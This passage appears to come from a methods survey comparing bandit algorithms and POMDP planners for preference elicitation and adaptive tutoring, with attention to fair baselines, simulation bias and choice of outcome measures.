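| UCB1 | Yes | No | No | 6.8 |
| UCB1 with its bonus set to zero | Yes | No | No | 8.6 |
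| Bandit that knows the two types | Yes | Yes | No | 9.5 |
| Planner | No | Yes | Yes | 9.8 |

UCB1 tries all three tickets and keeps returning to the bad ones, because its exploration bonus allows for noise that this example doesn't have. Without the bonus, it tries each ticket once and then books the best. A bandit algorithm programmed with the fact that there are only two types of customer can identify the customer's type from one trip on the morning flight.

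The planner therefore beats UCB1 by 3.0, but tuning UCB1 removes 1.8 of this lead, and giving it the planner's prior removes another 0.9. Only the remaining 0.3 comes from being able to ask before the first trip. UCB1 had more information than the planner in one respect and less in another, so the raw comparison can't show whether planning helped.

The length of the test can also decide which method wins. Castleman, Macar and Salleb-Aouissi (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems*, compared a bandit tutor with random questions, using 500 simulated students for each method. They gave the random method as many questions as a simpler version of their bandit had needed. Random questions led at first, probably because they covered more topics, but the bandit later overtook them. A shorter test would have made random questions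 the winner, so it is better to publish the whole performance curve than a single point.

### Bandit and POMDP tutors

Tutoring software is a useful test case because researchers have tried both bandits and POMDPs for choosing a student's exercises. The software can't observe what the student knows, so it estimates this from right and wrong answers. Unlike the utility function in Boutilier's model, this hidden state changes, because a good exercise teaches the student something.

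*Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2015) presents two bandit tutors that teach arithmetic to seven- and eight-year-olds through exercises with money. The simpler one, ZPDES, uses a pupil's progress on each type of exercise as the reward. It measures progress as the share of recent answers that were right, minus the share just before that. If a pupil gets one of four right and then three of the next four, the reward is 0.5. Exercises that the pupil always or never solves produce no reward. ZPDES picks exercises at random, with probabilities mostly proportional to these rewards.

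The other tutor, RiARiT, also has a table of the skills that each exercise requires and uses it to estimate the pupil's level in seven skills. For both tutors, a teacher specifies beforehand which exercises should become available as the pupil advances.

The researchers compared two tutors, RiARiT and ZPDES, with a fixed sequence designed by an expert. In simulations with 1,000 pupils and 100 exercises each, RiARiT did best, but in a study of 400 real pupils at 11 schools, ZPDES gave better results. The simulation may have favoured RiARiT because the simulated pupils' success depended on how their skill compared with the level of the exercise, which is close to what RiARiT assumes.

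The classroom results are harder to interpret than they appear. This table gives the average difficulty level pupils reached on each type of exercise.

| Exercise | Expert sequence | RiARiT | ZPDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one object | 5.42 | 4.47 | 2.79 |
| Giving change for one object | 1.66 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Buying two objects | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Giving change for two objects | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

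ZPDES did best on three types and much worse on the other. But pupils can only reach levels that the software offers, and ZPDES skipped the harder exercises on buying one object, so the levels depend on each tutor's choice of exercises as well as on what the pupils learned. The tests pupils took before and after using the software are a fairer measure, but the paper uses them to compare everyone who used the software with a control group. This comparison shows that the software helped, but it can't show which tutor helped most.

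In *A Comparison of Automatic Teaching Strategies for Heterogeneous Student Populations*, Clément, Oudeyer and Lopes (2016) tested ZPDES against a POMDP tutor. Their simulated students had to learn six skills, some of which were prerequisites for others. The POMDP did best when all the students matched the model it used. A version of ZPDES tuned for the same students came very close, and a version with hand-set parameters from the classroom study was slower.

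The researchers then simulated mixed classes of 600, in which students needed to learn the skills in three different orders.

| Class | After 50 exercises | After 200 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Similar orders | POMDP and tuned ZPDES ahead of hand-set ZPDES | No significant difference |
| Some very different orders | No significant difference | Hand-set ZPDES ahead of both |
| Orders that none of the tutors had as its model | No significant difference | Hand-set ZPDES ahead of both |

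A student model therefore helped when it fitted the students, but mostly by speeding up the early exercises. The researchers conclude that bandits with a graph of exercises are the better choice, because they need less computation and a simpler model. But their results don't show that planning made the POMDP lose, because the tuned bandit didn't plan ahead and also lost to the hand-set version in the same cases. The researchers had fitted both losing methods to one kind of student. A POMDP can include several kinds of student in its hidden state, just as the booking software allows for two types of customer, but the study didn't test one like that.

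### When a one-step rule does as well

Rafferty and colleagues' *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016) reported that a POMDP teacher could speed up learning in simulations and in experiments with people. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, repeated the simulations. In one task, the student must work out which number from 0 to 5 each of six letters stands for. The teacher can show an example, set a quiz question, or ask a question and then reveal the answer. Each action takes a certain number of seconds, and the teacher aims to teach the student in the least time.

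The baselines included random teaching and a rule that looks one step ahead and picks the example that gives the student the most information. For simulated students with some memory, the one-step rule and nearly all the planners took a median of 42 seconds, or six examples at seven seconds each. The simulation checked only after every third action whether the student had finished, so it may have missed small differences between the methods.

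In a harder task, the student had to guess a rule for sorting numbers. The planners beat random teaching overall but had no clear advantage over the one-step rule. On one version of the task, the one-step rule took 12 seconds in the replication but 230 in the original paper, where it was much slower than every other method. Brückner and Nioche had checked their understanding of the method with the original paper's first author, but they say the two programs may still differ in details. Whatever the cause, the planners' large advantage on that version depended on the baseline's implementation.

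The most elaborate planner averaged about 22 seconds of computing in the harder task, well over the original paper's three-second limit, while the one-step rule averaged 0.2 seconds. If computing time were ignored, the two would look equally practical.

A planner with a wrong model can do worse than random teaching. One planner assumed that students kept track of every possible answer. In the letter task, when the researchers paired it with simulated students who had no memory, 96% of them never learned the code, compared with 50% under random teaching and 32% under the one-step rule. After about a dozen actions, the planner gave only quiz questions, which taught the students nothing. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) also found that teaching gets significantly worse when the teacher doesn't know how the student learns, even if the student is very simple.

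### Hints for a million students

With enough data, a system can find good actions without modelling how students learn. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, used records from an online science tutor to choose the best hint or explanation to show after a wrong answer to each question. The bandit policy shows every student the same help for a given question. In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, it significantly improved results over choosing help at random. The method is close to explore-then-commit, with past students' records serving as the exploration phase.

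The amount of data was crucial. Schmucker and colleagues had over 23.8 million records for about 43,000 hints and explanations, or roughly 550 each. They cite an earlier study, with an average of 6.5 observations per action, in which Thompson sampling did only slightly better than random. If about half the students succeed, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 550 observations but about 20 with 6.5, which is too large to tell good hints from bad ones.

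The researchers also investigated whether choosing hints to suit each student would help further. They concluded that the differences between students may often be too small for personalization to add much. This comparison needed a baseline that gives everyone the best single hint, because a personalized policy could have beaten random hints just by avoiding the bad ones.

### Studies that include UCB

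Few studies of preference elicitation or interactive teaching use UCB as a baseline. The study of the robot that called for help compared its method with LinUCB, but fixed LinUCB's parameters before the test. Freedman and colleagues' hidden-utility bandit study didn't include UCB, and Wang and colleagues' *Preference Construction* uses it only inside the tree search. Castleman and colleagues mention tutors built on UCB, but there UCB is the proposed method rather than a baseline.

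Combrink, Marivate and Rosman (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Education*, compare UCB with two other rules in a simulation of a university that recommends support to students. There are four groups of students and four possible recommendations. In one group, for example, the right recommendation guarantees a pass, another gives a 25% chance, and the other two never work. One of the other rules chooses at random. The second, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the best-looking option but explores at random 1% of the time. UCB had the highest average rewards overall.

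This is weak evidence that UCB suits such problems. The researchers reported only one exploration rate for the epsilon-greedy agent, 1%, which means it explores once per hundred students on average. They also assumed that the system had already sorted the students into the right groups and could see whether each one passed. That leaves out the hardest part of elicitation, finding out what someone needs. One group passes whatever the university recommends, so its results don't help compare the agents.

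*Survey Bandits with Regret Guarantees* (2020) presents SurveyUCB, a UCB method that can ask questions as it serves a series of users. It asks each user only about features that could still affect the reward of some option, then chooses the option with the highest plausible reward and observes the result. If "A or B?" were the only question available in the booking example, SurveyUCB should eventually learn to book the flight each customer names. That is worth 0.85 after subtracting the penalty for asking, as much as the best fixed schedule. SurveyUCB would therefore be a much harder baseline to beat than UCB1, but it still relies on observing the customers' utilities after their trips.

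### What to measure

The best method can depend on the measure. In the booking example, the five-question schedule most often finds the preferred flight, the schedule with no questions burdens the customer least, and the planner does best only on reward minus query cost. That is the right measure if the query cost is accurate, but the query cost is often a guess. A study should therefore also report how many questions each method asked and how often it found the best option, so that readers can apply a different query cost.

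In tutoring, the reward is often a stand-in for learning. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) gives no reward for a wrong answer. For a right answer, the reward is the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest exercise available. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a direct measure of learning gains.

The formula also makes the expected reward depend on the easiest exercise available. If a student's ability is 2 points above that exercise, the expected reward is highest for exercises the student solves half the time. If the school then adds an exercise 5 points below the student's ability, the expected reward is highest for exercises the student solves 75% of the time, although neither the student nor the other exercises have changed. A tutor could therefore earn a high reward without teaching more than other tutors.

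*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) rewards a tutor for each task the student completes and subtracts a small penalty for time, much like a query cost. It also adds reward terms based on three theories of learning. A tutor that maximizes the total reward partly follows those theories, so a fair comparison also needs an outcome measure that doesn't assume they are right.

Even direct outcomes can conflict. Schmucker and colleagues found that the best help for retrying a question wasn't always the best for later questions. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* compared its course scheduler with two baselines by considering learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together. Dropout matters because a method could raise the average score of those who finish by causing weaker students to quit.

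### Simulated and real users

Simulations let a tester calculate the true reward, because the tester chose the utility functions. But if the simulated people answer exactly as the planner assumes, the test only shows how well the planner works when its model is right. In the booking example, the planner does worse than the one-question schedule when customers repeat their mistakes.

A better test uses several kinds of simulated people, including some that don't fit the planner's model. Brückner and Nioche paired six teaching methods with three kinds of student, which revealed the 96% failure rate. Wang and colleagues varied the share of biased answers when testing their method of inferring preferences. Its score for ordering pairs of options correctly fell from 0.936 with no biased answers to 0.882 with 20%.

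Some baselines may be unacceptable in tests with real people. Clement and colleagues didn't give pupils random exercises, because these led to too many errors and changed too suddenly for many pupils. Schmucker and colleagues could use a random baseline because experts had written all the hints, so even a poor choice was unlikely to do much harm.

The tester can't observe a real person's utility function, so the reward has to come from something visible, such as whether a customer keeps what they bought. The tester can also show each person both methods' recommendations, unlabeled, and ask which they prefer. This question should be different from those the methods asked, because otherwise a method could do well by repeating the person's earlier answers back to them.
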